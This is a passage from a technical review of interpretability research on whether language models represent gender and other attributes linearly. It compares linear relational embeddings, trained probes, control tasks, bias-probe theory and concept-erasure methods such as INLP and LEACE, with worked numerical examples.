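| Tense | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
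| Fact or opinion | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Truth | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The LRE did well only on truth. For tense in Llama, it agreed with the model less often than the shuffled probe did, while the trained probe agreed almost perfectly. A researcher using only the LRE would wrongly conclude that neither model represents tense linearly. In Gemma, no method found a linear representation of fact versus opinion, but Gemma's probabilities on that question hardly varied from sentence to sentence, so there was little variation for a probe to reproduce.

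The size of the gap is less informative, because the comparison changed more than the fitting method. The LRE used five examples, while the probe was trained on at least 6,400 sentences. The LRE also needed a different prompt, and the models behaved differently with it. The outputs leaned strongly towards "False" on fact versus opinion in Llama, and they leaned towards "Arabic" and "Swahili" on language in Gemma. Valer and colleagues suggest that the prompt may be the cause. If so, the wording of the prompt explains some of the LRE's failures, and a proper comparison would use the same prompt for both methods.

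The biased cases also show that a low divergence is not enough. For fact versus opinion in Llama, the LRE had a lower divergence than the probe (0.02 versus 0.10), but its F1 score was close to that of the shuffled control.

The training objective made much less difference. Valer and colleagues also trained a support vector machine on Llama's top answers, ignoring the probabilities. Its F1 scores were between 0.85 and 0.98, within 0.03 of the probe's on every attribute, but its divergences were much larger, at 0.17 to 0.79 compared with 0.02 to 0.10 for the probe. Either training method would therefore do for testing whether a linear function can reproduce the model's top answer, and the choice matters only for reproducing how confident the model is.

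### Rewording the question

Valer and colleagues then varied the question. They asked for the language of a sentence in English, Italian, Spanish and Chinese, and they asked about truth with three pairs of answer words. These are the probe's F1 scores at the same middle layers:

| Question | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Language, asked in English | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Language, asked in Italian | 0.90 | 0.51 |
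| Language, asked in Spanish | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Language, asked in Chinese | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Truth, "True" or "False" | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truth, "Valid" or "Invalid" | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Truth, "Yes" or "No" | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The abstract says that rephrasing affects relational linearity "differently", while the conclusion calls the effect slight. "Slight" accurately describes the effect on the truth question at these layers and most of the results for Llama, but it understates the effect in Gemma, where asking in Italian or Spanish lowered the score by about 12 points compared with English or Chinese. Gemma's truth scores also varied substantially with the answer words in earlier layers, though hardly at all by the middle layers.

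The probe's input comes from the sentence alone, so rewording the question can change only the model's answers. The score falls for Italian, probably because Gemma's answers to the Italian question follow the sentence's hidden state less closely. For gender, a simple first check is to compare the model's answers across templates before fitting any map. If two templates give the same probabilities for "woman" and "man" for every subject, a probe of this kind must score the same on both.

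### The scaling factor and the layer

The LRE has settings that a trained probe doesn't need, and β is the most troublesome. Hernandez and colleagues used one value, 2.25, for every relation in GPT-J. Valer and colleagues searched from 0.5 to 5 for each attribute, using a tenth of the data. For Llama, the best value for three of the four attributes was 5, the highest they tried. An even higher value might have worked better, so the table may understate the LRE's performance. For Gemma, the best values ranged from 0.5 to 5.

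For a relation with two answers, one can work out exactly what β does. Suppose again that only "woman" and "man" compete, with output vectors u₁ and u₂, and ignore the final normalization. Write

a(s) = (u₁ − u₂) · (W s) and c = (u₁ − u₂) · b.

The LRE answers "woman" when β a(s) + c is positive, which for a positive β means

a(s) > −c / β.

Changing β therefore moves the cut-off between the two answers but never changes the order of the names along a(s). In the earlier example with invented states, a(s) was 2 for the women and 0 for the men, and c was −2.5. When β is 1, the cut-off is 2.5, so every name is classified as male. When β is 2.25, the cut-off is about 1.1, so every name is classified correctly. The matrix separates the names equally well in both cases.

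A low faithfulness score for gender may therefore mean only that the cut-off is in the wrong place. One could avoid this problem by pairing each name the model calls a woman with each name it calls a man, and measuring the percentage of pairs in which a(s) is higher for the woman. This score doesn't depend on β. It would be 100 percent in the example and about 50 percent for a matrix that carried no information about gender. It would also help show whether results like the 53 percent in OLMo-3-7B come from a bad cut-off or from a matrix that doesn't distinguish the names.

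The best layer depends on the attribute and on the method. In Llama, Valer and colleagues' probe already detected language and tense well in early layers, while its scores for truth and for fact versus opinion peaked in the middle layers. In the last layers the divergence often rose, but the F1 scores stayed high. The LRE for athletes and their sports, however, collapsed after layer 17 of GPT-J. These are different models and attributes, but a late collapse of the LRE is poor evidence that the later layers no longer contain the information. Valer and colleagues needed about 30 minutes to fit an LRE at one layer and about 40 minutes to run their probe on all layers, so the probe makes it much easier to check whether a result depends on the layer.

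### Do the methods at least rank relations alike?

Fitting methods might give different values for how linear each relation is but still rank the relations similarly. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* fits its maps by ridge regression, which penalizes large matrix entries, because the training pairs alone don't determine the matrix. The researchers compared this with ordinary regression, in which they chose the smallest matrix that fits. Ridge regression predicted new pairs better and gave more stable results across splits of the data, but both methods ranked the relations by faithfulness in nearly the same order.

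The researchers also repeated their comparison of faithfulness and cosine similarity using each model's own chat format and eight examples in the prompt. The two scores remained strongly related, which is evidence against a large effect of prompt format. But both scores measure regression maps, so we can't tell from them whether regression and the LRE would rank relations alike.

The rankings seem to agree at the extremes. The relation between companies and their CEOs, which has an LRE faithfulness of 6 percent in GPT-J, is also near the bottom by the cosine measure. Word forms do well with the full LRE, and in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* they also do well with only the LRE's matrix. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues found a near-perfect fit for word forms with a third method, but that method would fit random vectors too.

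The distances between relations, however, depend on the measure. The CEO relation scores 0.62 on the cosine measure, compared with 0.94 for landmarks and their countries, even though an LRE almost never gives the right CEO's name. A cut-off for calling a relation linear, such as 60 percent, is therefore meaningful only for a particular measure.

### When linearity must be shared

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove in *All or None* that, for one kind of linearity and under certain conditions, a relation is linear either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. Under those conditions, this kind of linearity can't be an accident of how one model arranges its hidden states, which can differ even between models that give identical probabilities.

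The simplest case takes only a few lines. Let h(x) be the final state after a text x, and v(t) the output layer's vector for token t. For any fixed reference token t₀,

log [p(t) / p(t₀)] = h(x) · (v(t) − v(t₀)).

A second model with the same probabilities has the same value on the left for every text and token. Suppose both models have d numbers in each state. Choose d tokens whose differences v(t) − v(t₀) are linearly independent, and stack these differences as the rows of a matrix V. With a prime for the second model, this gives

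V h(x) = V′ h′(x), so h(x) = V⁻¹ V′ h′(x) = M h′(x).

The same matrix M converts the second model's states into the first model's for every text. M is invertible if the first model's states also span all d dimensions.

Now suppose the relation is linear in the first model. If s is a text about someone and q is a question about that person's gender, this means that h(s + q) = A h(s) + a, where s + q is the text followed by the question. Replacing h with M h′ and multiplying by the inverse of M gives

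h′(s + q) = (M⁻¹ A M) h′(s) + M⁻¹ a.

The relation is also linear in the second model, with a different matrix. The same argument works in reverse, so the relation can't be linear in only one model.

The full theorem also covers models whose states have different lengths, and states with parts that have no effect on the output. Two models with the same probabilities can differ in any way in those parts, even nonlinearly, so the theorem requires the linear relation to involve only the parts that affect the output. It also allows the relation to be linear just for the answers of interest, such as "woman" and "man".

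Similarly, parallel differences, like those between "woman" and "man" and between "queen" and "king", are guaranteed to stay parallel only within the part of the representation that affects the output. Yet researchers who plot the main directions of variation often see parallel differences without first removing the other parts. Marconato and colleagues conclude that something beyond the probabilities, perhaps the training algorithm or the architecture, tends to make representations more regular than the theorem requires.

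By the theorem, the wording and the output probabilities together determine whether exact linearity in this sense holds. If two fitting methods disagree about it, at least one is wrong. A researcher can't explain the disagreement by saying that the model could equally well have arranged its states some other way.

The theorem does not establish which relations are linear, however. It treats every wording as a separate relation, so gender could be linear for one template and not for another. It also assumes that the relation holds exactly for every text, whereas real maps are approximate and researchers test them on selected subjects. The most serious gap for the gender results is that the theorem applies only to final states, while Hernandez and colleagues took their gender maps from layer 4 or earlier. Two models can compute the same output in different ways, and the theorem does not restrict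 their early layers.

It also does not apply directly to any two of the models in these experiments, because it assumes a shared vocabulary and identical probabilities, and real models have similar probabilities at best. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that a small KL divergence between two models' probabilities does not guarantee similar representations.

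In their construction, each state in the first model lies closest to the vector of its most likely token. They build a second model by exchanging the token vectors among the tokens and moving the states to match, so that each state keeps its angle to its top token's vector. As the token vectors get longer, softmax gives almost all the probability to the top token in both models, and the divergence between the models approaches zero. But the groups of states have different neighbours in the second model, and for some exchanges no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

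In experiments, Nielsen and colleagues also found that image classifiers trained on the same pictures performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. They define a stricter distance, based on how log-probabilities vary, and prove that models close by that measure must have similar representations. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this measure. Large language models may therefore have more similar representations than the worst case allows, but this extrapolates from small networks. The theorem gives no reason to expect that a gender map that works in GPT-J has a counterpart in OLMo-3-7B.

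### An experiment that would settle it for gender

The existing studies have not varied both the wording and the fitting method for gender relations. Hernandez and colleagues varied the wording, but not for gender, while Valer and colleagues varied both but studied attributes of whole sentences. To fill this gap, researchers would fit every method to every template for each gender relation, using the same model and subjects.

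The templates should differ more than the 2023 ones did. Some could ask about a typical member of an occupation and others about a particular person. They could use "woman" and "man", "female" and "male", or "she" and "he", and mention the two options in either order. Each template should appear with and without completed examples, because the examples may hide the effect of the wording. The methods should include at least the LRE, ridge regression and a probe trained on the model's probabilities, all applied at the same layers.

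The researchers should keep every subject, whether or not the model's answer matches a stereotype, and compare each map with the model's answer to the same prompt. They would also need far more than 19 names. With 400 test names and agreement of about 80 percent, the standard error would be 2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect most differences that matter.

Fitting a map on one template and testing it on another would be especially useful. If the maps transfer and the methods agree, the linearity of gender is a property of the model. If the trained probes succeed with every template but the LRE fails, gender is linearly readable, but the derivatives are a poor guide to it. If the model gives different genders for the same occupation depending on the template, there is no single relation between occupation and gender to call linear, and researchers would have to report a score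 for each template.

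## Can a high score arise without reading the attribute?

A gender map can score highly with every template and fitting method without reading gender. With only two possible answers, a map can often match the model by chance or by always giving the same answer. A trained probe can also succeed by reading something correlated with gender, such as occupation.

### Eleven names and two answers

The LRE for first names agreed with GPT-J on 80 percent of 11 test names, which is about 9. Suppose a fair coin had chosen between "woman" and "man" each time. Of the 2,048 equally likely sequences of 11 tosses, 55 give exactly 9 right answers, 11 give 10 and one gives all 11, so

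P(at least 9 of 11) = (55 + 11 + 1) / 2,048 = 3.3 percent.

Coin tosses are therefore an unlikely explanation for 9 right answers, but they would be a plausible explanation for 8, since they give at least 8 right answers 11.3 percent of the time.

A constant answer is harder to rule out, because an LRE with a weak subject part returns the same token for every subject. If 7 of the 11 names share a gender, always giving that gender scores 64 percent. Filtering out the model's unexpected answers can make the labels more lopsided. GPT-J gave the listed gender for about 16 of 22 personal characteristics. If the 22 were evenly divided and GPT-J missed only characteristics listed as "woman", 11 of the remaining 16 would be labelled "man". A constant answer would then score 69 percent, not far below the LRE's 77 percent. The 98 percent for occupations is harder to explain this way, since nearly all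 of the ten or so remaining occupations would need the same label.

The 53 percent score for first names in OLMo-3-7B is weaker than it looks. Rohweder and colleagues used 16 of the 19 names as examples, eight in the prompt and eight to compute the map, and then scored the map on all 19. If the model gives only two different answers, always giving the more common one would score at least 53 percent, or 10 names. They also chose the layer and β on the same names, which should have raised the score.

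Across 24 repetitions by Hernandez and colleagues, the score had a standard deviation of 16 points. Testing a different 11 of the 19 names each time would have produced a standard deviation of about 8 points even if the map had always got the same names right. The choice of examples must therefore change the map itself.

The 264 draws overlap, since each of the 19 names comes up in about 14 of them. Treating the draws as independent tests would give an 80 percent score a standard error of 2.5 points, but with only 19 names it is about 9 points. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) measured how often this kind of mistake can produce false alarms. They trained probes on pure noise, split each dataset in five different ways and treated the five results as independent. A test that should have raised a false alarm 5 percent of the time did so 22 to 37 percent of the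 time. Hernandez and colleagues don't make this mistake, since they report only means and standard deviations. In their main plot, they also mark the relations with at least 30 test subjects, which include none of the gender relations.

### Answers that begin with the same token

Rohweder and colleagues audited the dataset for answers that share a first token, a problem that doesn't affect "woman" and "man". For each relation, they calculated the share of distinct answers whose first token also begins another answer. This share exceeded 25 percent in 6 of the 47 relations and was highest for mothers (61 percent), fathers (58 percent) and universities (45 percent).

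OLMo-3-7B answered "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the university relation. A map that always returned "University" would therefore match the model's answer for 59 percent of them, the same faithfulness that Rohweder and colleagues measured. Their score is thus no evidence that the map extracts where a particular person studied. For mothers and fathers, shared tokens can only have raised the scores, which were still only 7 percent, so those maps clearly failed.

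The error was more extreme for years. OLMo's tokenizer makes the space before a number a separate token, so the map and the model both output a space, and the two relations about US presidents scored 100 percent. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74 and 79 percent. Hernandez and colleagues had left years out of their LLaMA-13B results for a similar reason. That model splits years into digits, and every birth year in the dataset begins with 1.

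First-token scoring can also be too strict. "Delhi" counts as wrong for India because the listed answer begins with "New". The same method is too lenient when it accepts a bare "N" for Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau. Shared first tokens are a problem only for certain relations, since 33 of the 47 have none in GPT-J's vocabulary.

### Names that evoke someone else

The audit also found subjects whose names seem to evoke a different entity. Rohweder and colleagues noticed this with their entity lens, which reads a subject's state without reference to any relation. For Barry Sobel, an actor, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For another actor, Rolf Thommessen, the top token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on digital whistleblowing. The star "rho01 Cnc" evoked "machining",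 because CNC also refers to computer-controlled machine tools. The last few tokens of a name seem to dominate, and the first name is often not enough to correct the association.

Faithfulness compares the map only with the model, so it can't detect such mix-ups. If both treat Barry Sobel as the rabbi, that counts as a success. A gender relation would hide the error completely, since both Sobels are men. The evidence comes from a handful of examples and from a lens that may not reflect what the model uses, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers and checking which entity a model associates with each name, but they tested neither.

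### Control tasks for trained probes

A trained probe can also reach a high score by memorizing which label goes with which word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

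They tested this on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the spread of transformers.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 1 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

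The neural network and the linear probe have almost the same accuracy on the real labels, but the neural network learned the random labels nearly as well as the real ones. This supports the preference for linear probes, although even they memorized a lot. The last row also complicates comparisons between layers, since layer 1's slightly higher accuracy may be only because the word's identity is easier to read there.

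For gender, the value of a control task depends on how researchers split the data. A probe can't predict the random label of a word that was absent from its training set, so if every test name is new, it will score at about chance on the control task, which then adds nothing to ordinary accuracy. The control is essential when the same 40 occupations appear in both training and test sentences, because the probe may have memorized that "nurse" goes with "woman".

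Later researchers disputed what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier learned the random labels with 74 percent accuracy. This would make it the least selective method in the study, although the study's other tests indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels given the hidden states, so a probe that needs a lot of data or many parameters gets a worse score.

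### Reading occupation, wording or rarity instead

A probe can score well even on new names by reading a property that correlates with gender throughout the dataset. Suppose 80 percent of the women's names in a list are rare and 80 percent of the men's are common. A probe that reads only how common a name is will score 80 percent on both old and new names. If researchers match the women's and men's names by frequency, the same probe's score falls to 50 percent.

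Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, found a gender direction that tends to follow occupational stereotypes. They trained a BERT model on Dutch text and fitted linear classifiers to its vectors for gendered words. Gender became clearly separable around the twentieth pass through the training data. They then applied the direction to occupation words in sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). It gave the right gender far more often when the occupation fitted the stereotype, and it classified generic job titles as male even when the sentence was about a woman. So the classifier separates gendered words well but does not reliably identify the gender of the person in the sentence. The model may still represent that person's gender at another position, such as the pronoun.

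Wording can be a much stronger signal than a name. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct identified the gender of the name at the end of a message with at most 72 percent accuracy. Probes that classified the wording as associated with women or with men reached about 98 percent, whichever gender the name suggested. The probes used an average over all positions, which favours wording because the name takes up only a small part of the message. Still, a "gender" probe trained on messages where name and wording agree could rely almost entirely on the wording.

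Researchers can adapt a control task to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another prompt will lead to the right answer. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading only the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. At the layers they focused on, all 50 real probes did better than their controls. For gender, researchers could similarly shuffle the labels among people with the same occupation. If the real probe does better than that control, occupation can't account for the difference.

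### A theory of when bias probes fail

Hai and Li developed a theory of how much a linear probe can detect, mainly to help auditors interpret low scores. It also explains why high scores are easy to get. They measure success by the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen text from one group above one from the other, so chance is 0.5.

They assume that the hidden states of texts about two groups form two clusters with the same spread, with centres s standard deviations apart. Only a share α of the texts contains a marker, such as "man" or "woman". The other texts lie midway between the clusters and contain no information about their label. When one picks a text from each group, both have markers with probability α², and one does with probability 2α(1 − α), in which case they are only half as far apart. Otherwise the comparison is a coin toss. The highest possible AUC is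 therefore

AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the clusters are far apart, both values of Φ are practically 1, which leaves

AUC = 1 − (1 − α)²/2.

This gives 1 when every text has a marker, 0.755 when 30 percent do, and 0.549 when 5 percent do.

To test the formula, Hai and Li wrote 5,440 prompts about gender, race, religion and age. Each attribute had 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in the marker, and 680 neutral sentences about a "person" or an "individual". They tested BERT-base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2. When every sentence had a marker, the AUC was 1.000 for every model and attribute. When 30 percent of 300 sentences had one, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73. They estimated s once for each model and attribute and used it to predict the scores for nine values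 of α, with a median error of 0.015.

This test is not very demanding. The neutral sentences had random labels, so any probe that recognizes the markers perfectly would follow the predicted curve, whatever the shape of the clusters. The more useful result is that an AUC of 1.000 conveys little, since any s above about 4 produces it. The values for gender ranged from 8 in Qwen to 19 in the largest GPT-2. A perfect score on sentences containing "man" or "woman" is evidence that the probe can detect those words, but not that the model links "plumber" with men.

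The theory also gives the sample size an audit needs. If there are n₁ and n₂ test texts in the two groups, a useless probe's AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)].

With 150 texts in each group, the standard error of the AUC under chance is 0.033, so the AUC must exceed about 0.555 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. If only 5 percent of the texts contain markers, even the best probe would usually fail this test, and Hai and Li argue that the auditor should then report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased. For 11 names, six of one gender and five of the other, the threshold from the same formula is about 0.80.

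Two further conditions concern how the states are arranged. The clusters must not lie on a strongly curved surface, because curvature limits the straight-line distances that a linear probe depends on. Hai and Li confirmed this on artificial spheres but couldn't measure curvature precisely in language models. The attribute's direction also must not overlap too much with another property that varies strongly. Hai and Li made gender labels in the training data correlate with whether a sentence was about a profession or a character trait, then tested the probe on balanced data. The AUC fell from 0.699 with no correlation to 0.615 with a correlation of 0.8. They tried only one random sample at each setting, and the AUCs at intermediate correlations were noisy.

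Their check on the neutral "person" sentences is the most relevant to gender stereotypes. They applied the probe trained on "man" and "woman" sentences to neutral sentences about 16 occupations with known stereotypes, and its AUC was between 0.69 and 0.87. The probe can't have learned the stereotypes from its labels, because each occupation appeared equally often with both genders. This is good evidence that the models' states for "person" sentences lean towards the stereotypical gender, though 16 occupations is again a small sample.

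A second probe, trained on the neutral sentences themselves, reached an AUC of 1.000, and Hai and Li conclude that the stereotype is fully encoded. This result is much weaker evidence, because they split the data by combination of occupation and sentence frame, so the same occupation could apparently appear in both the training and test sets in different frames. A probe could then memorize the label of each of the 16 occupations, and it might have reached the same perfect score even if those labels had been assigned at random.

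### How far the defenders' replies go

Hernandez and colleagues report that each LRE consistently did better than random guessing. For relations with two possible answers, random guessing is a weak baseline, and always giving the same answer can beat it. They also note that relations whose answers are easier or harder to guess at random fall at opposite ends of their results.

Relations with many possible answers give stronger evidence against guessing. The LRE for past tenses matched GPT-J 95 percent of the time with 76 possible answers, though copying the start of the verb may sometimes be enough. Copying can't explain the result for capitals, where the map was right for about 14 of 16 countries with 24 possible answers. Random guessing would match that score less than once in a quadrillion attempts. The sample is hardly larger than the one for first names, but each right answer is far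 more informative because there are more possible answers. This rules out guessing as a general explanation for high faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the gender maps in particular read gender.

The objections to trained probes mostly don't apply to the LRE, which isn't trained. If GPT-J predicts a person's gender from their occupation, an LRE that does the same accurately describes the model.

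*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) measured how far first names lie along a gender direction and asked the model whether each name was male or female. Both the position along the direction and the model's probability of "female" correlated with the share of women among people who have the name. A model that gave the same answer for every name could not produce these correlations, but differences in how common the names are could still contribute to them.

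Editing provides the most direct evidence that the gender maps contain information about gender. Edits derived from the matrix turned "man" into "woman" and "woman" into "man" at least 94 percent of the time, and a matrix with no information about gender could not supply such edits.

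## Is the linear component used, and is anything left outside it?

Successful edits don't show how much of GPT-J's information about gender the maps miss, or whether the model relies on the same directions when nobody edits its states. To find out, researchers delete the linear component from the vectors and look for what remains, or change it and see how the output changes.

### Deleting one direction

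To make words such as "nurse" neutral, Bolukbasi and colleagues used their gender direction g and replaced each such word's vector w with

w′ = w − (w · g) g,

which has no component along g. They also made the neutral words equally distant from both words in pairs such as "she" and "he".

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested what gender information was left. They took the 500 words that originally lay furthest towards the female side and the 500 furthest towards the male side, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm then divided the 1,000 words into two groups by the closeness of their vectors, without seeing any labels. In a second test, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. They also ran both tests on GN-GloVe, a set of word vectors trained to confine gender to a single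 number that can then be dropped.

| Word vectors | Clusters match gender, before | Clusters match gender, after | Classifier accuracy, before | Classifier accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Deleting the gender direction leaves "nurse" no closer to "she" than to "he", but still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Deleting one direction out of 300 hardly changes the distances between words, so words with the same stereotype stay together. After the deletion, the number of male-leaning words among a profession's nearest neighbours still correlated at 0.61 with the profession's original position along the gender direction, compared with 0.75 before.

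These were the most stereotyped words in the vocabulary, so the scores would probably be lower for typical words. The tests also can't show that the remaining information is nonlinear, because a classifier with a curved boundary can also use other linear directions, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had deleted only one.

### Deleting directions until linear classifiers fail

In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions to delete. Each round has three steps:

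1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Delete the direction of the classifier's weights from every vector, so that this classifier can no longer distinguish the groups.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and stop if it does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The four names with invented states show why one round may not be enough. Their probe had weights (1, −1). Deleting that direction replaces both numbers in each state with their average, which gives (2, 2) for Anna, (4, 4) for Maria, (1, 1) for Peter and (3, 3) for Paul. The women now average 3 and the men 2, and a new classifier with a cut-off of 1.5 classifies three of the four names correctly. A second round of INLP deletes the direction (1, 1), but this leaves (0, 0) for everyone, so it also removes all the other information in the states.

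Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection to GloVe vectors, using 7,500 words each from female-leaning, male-leaning and neutral groups. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling female-leaning from male-leaning words fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent, which is chance. A small neural network still reached 85 percent, but the kind of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used was also at chance. The failure of one nonlinear classifier is therefore poor evidence that the information is gone.

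Ten rounds of INLP lowered linear accuracy to 54.4 percent, while deleting the differences between ten hand-picked pairs, such as "she" and "he", lowered it only to 80.7 percent. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. But the number of rounds depends as much on INLP as on gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) obtained comparable protection against linear classifiers by deleting a single direction, the difference between the two groups' averages, and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less. For the four names, that difference is (2, 0), so deleting it leaves only the second number, which is 1 or 3 in both groups.

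### Deleting as little as possible

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average vector. They then worked out the smallest change that makes the averages equal. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), replaces each vector x with

r(x) = x − S⁻¹ P S (x − μ),

where μ is the average of all vectors. The matrix S rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. P then keeps only the part that correlates with the label, S⁻¹ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x. If S has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place. For a label with two values, the formula simplifies to

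r(x) = x − k d, with k = [d · C⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [d · C⁻¹ d],

where d is the difference between the group averages and C is the covariance matrix of the vectors.

For the four names, d is (2, 0), μ is (3, 2), and C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). These give k = (x₁ − x₂ − 1)/2, so LEACE subtracts x₁ − x₂ − 1, the earlier probe's score, from the first number.

| Name | State | Probe score | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
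|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (3, 1) | +1 | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Maria | (5, 3) | +1 | (4, 4) | (4, 3) |
| Peter | (1, 1) | −1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Paul | (3, 3) | −1 | (3, 3) | (4, 3) |

Anna now has the same state as Peter, and Maria the same state as Paul. LEACE uses both the difference between averages and the probe's weights, which Yao and colleagues distinguish. The difference gives the direction of the change, and the weights determine its size. The average squared change is 1. Setting everyone's first number to 3 would also make the averages equal, but the average squared change would be 2.

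If the groups have the same average vector, no linear classifier can have a lower average loss than the best classifier that gives everyone the same score. This holds for any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. A linear classifier's average score for a group is its score for the group's average vector, so convexity means that its average loss is at least as high as it would be if every vector were replaced with its group's average. When those averages are equal, the replacement gives everyone the same score.

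The guarantee has limits even for linear readers. It holds exactly only for the data used to compute the change, and it covers only convex losses, which don't include accuracy. Suppose three women have the values −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and three men have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression will learn nothing, but the rule "negative means woman" is right for four of the six. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about rankings, where a linear score can still be informative when the averages are equal.

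### What nonlinear readers recover

A nonlinear classifier can still tell two groups apart when their averages are equal. For example, if the women's values are −2 and 2 and the men's are −1 and 1, both groups average zero and LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the values gives 4 for the women and 1 for the men.

Real vectors contain a lot of gender information that a linear classifier can't use. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that after LEACE, a classifier still predicted gender with 96.3 percent accuracy from GloVe vectors and 98.6 percent from biographies. The classifier must have been nonlinear, since LEACE leaves a linear one at chance. LEACE did make the information harder to extract. The description length of the GloVe labels, which measures how much a classifier has to learn to predict them, rose from 0.1 to 3.5 kilobits. FaRM, a nonlinear deletion method, raised it to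 25.3 kilobits and lowered accuracy to 52.7 percent. But FaRM also reduced the vectors' agreement with human ratings of word similarity from 0.70 to 0.57, compared with 0.69 after LEACE.

This does not necessarily mean that models represent gender nonlinearly, because a nonlinear classifier could be inferring gender from topic. After the deletion, the vector for "nurse" still has other caring professions as neighbours, and the classifier can learn that one cluster of words leans female and another leans male. Such inferences are often correct because most of the word labels in these tests reflect stereotypes. Shuffling the labels within each topic would again be a useful control.

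More recent methods also try to prevent nonlinear classifiers from finding gender. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) first apply LEACE and then remove the largest differences between the groups' covariances, which would deal with the values −2, 2, −1 and 1. Next, they train a small neural network to predict gender and repeatedly move each vector to weaken the network's prediction. They limit each move to directions in which nearby natural vectors vary, to avoid damaging other information. They retrain the network every eight rounds because a new one can find information that the old one missed.

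Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to compress a vector and another to reconstruct the original from the compressed version plus the gender label. They penalize any statistical dependence between the compressed version and gender. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is zero, the compressed version contains everything except gender. The proof assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the vector, which is false for text in which most nurses are women. They acknowledge that without this assumption, no method can delete gender completely and keep everything else.

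Belrose and colleagues suspect that it is practically impossible to stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering gender without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, gender could be as hard to recover from the vectors as a message from encrypted text. Researchers can therefore show that gender information remains by finding a classifier that recovers it, but they can't rule it out just because every classifier they tried has failed.

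### Gender can remain within each occupation

Even linear information can survive if one looks at part of the data. Suppose that 80 percent of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20 percent are engineers, with the proportions reversed for men. After LEACE, one of the numbers in their states might look like this:

| | Nurses | Engineers | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3 | 8 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4 |
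| Men | 0 | 5 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4 |

LEACE has made the overall averages for women and men equal, as intended. But within each occupation, the women's number is 3 higher than the men's, so anyone who knows a person's occupation can tell their gender from the number.

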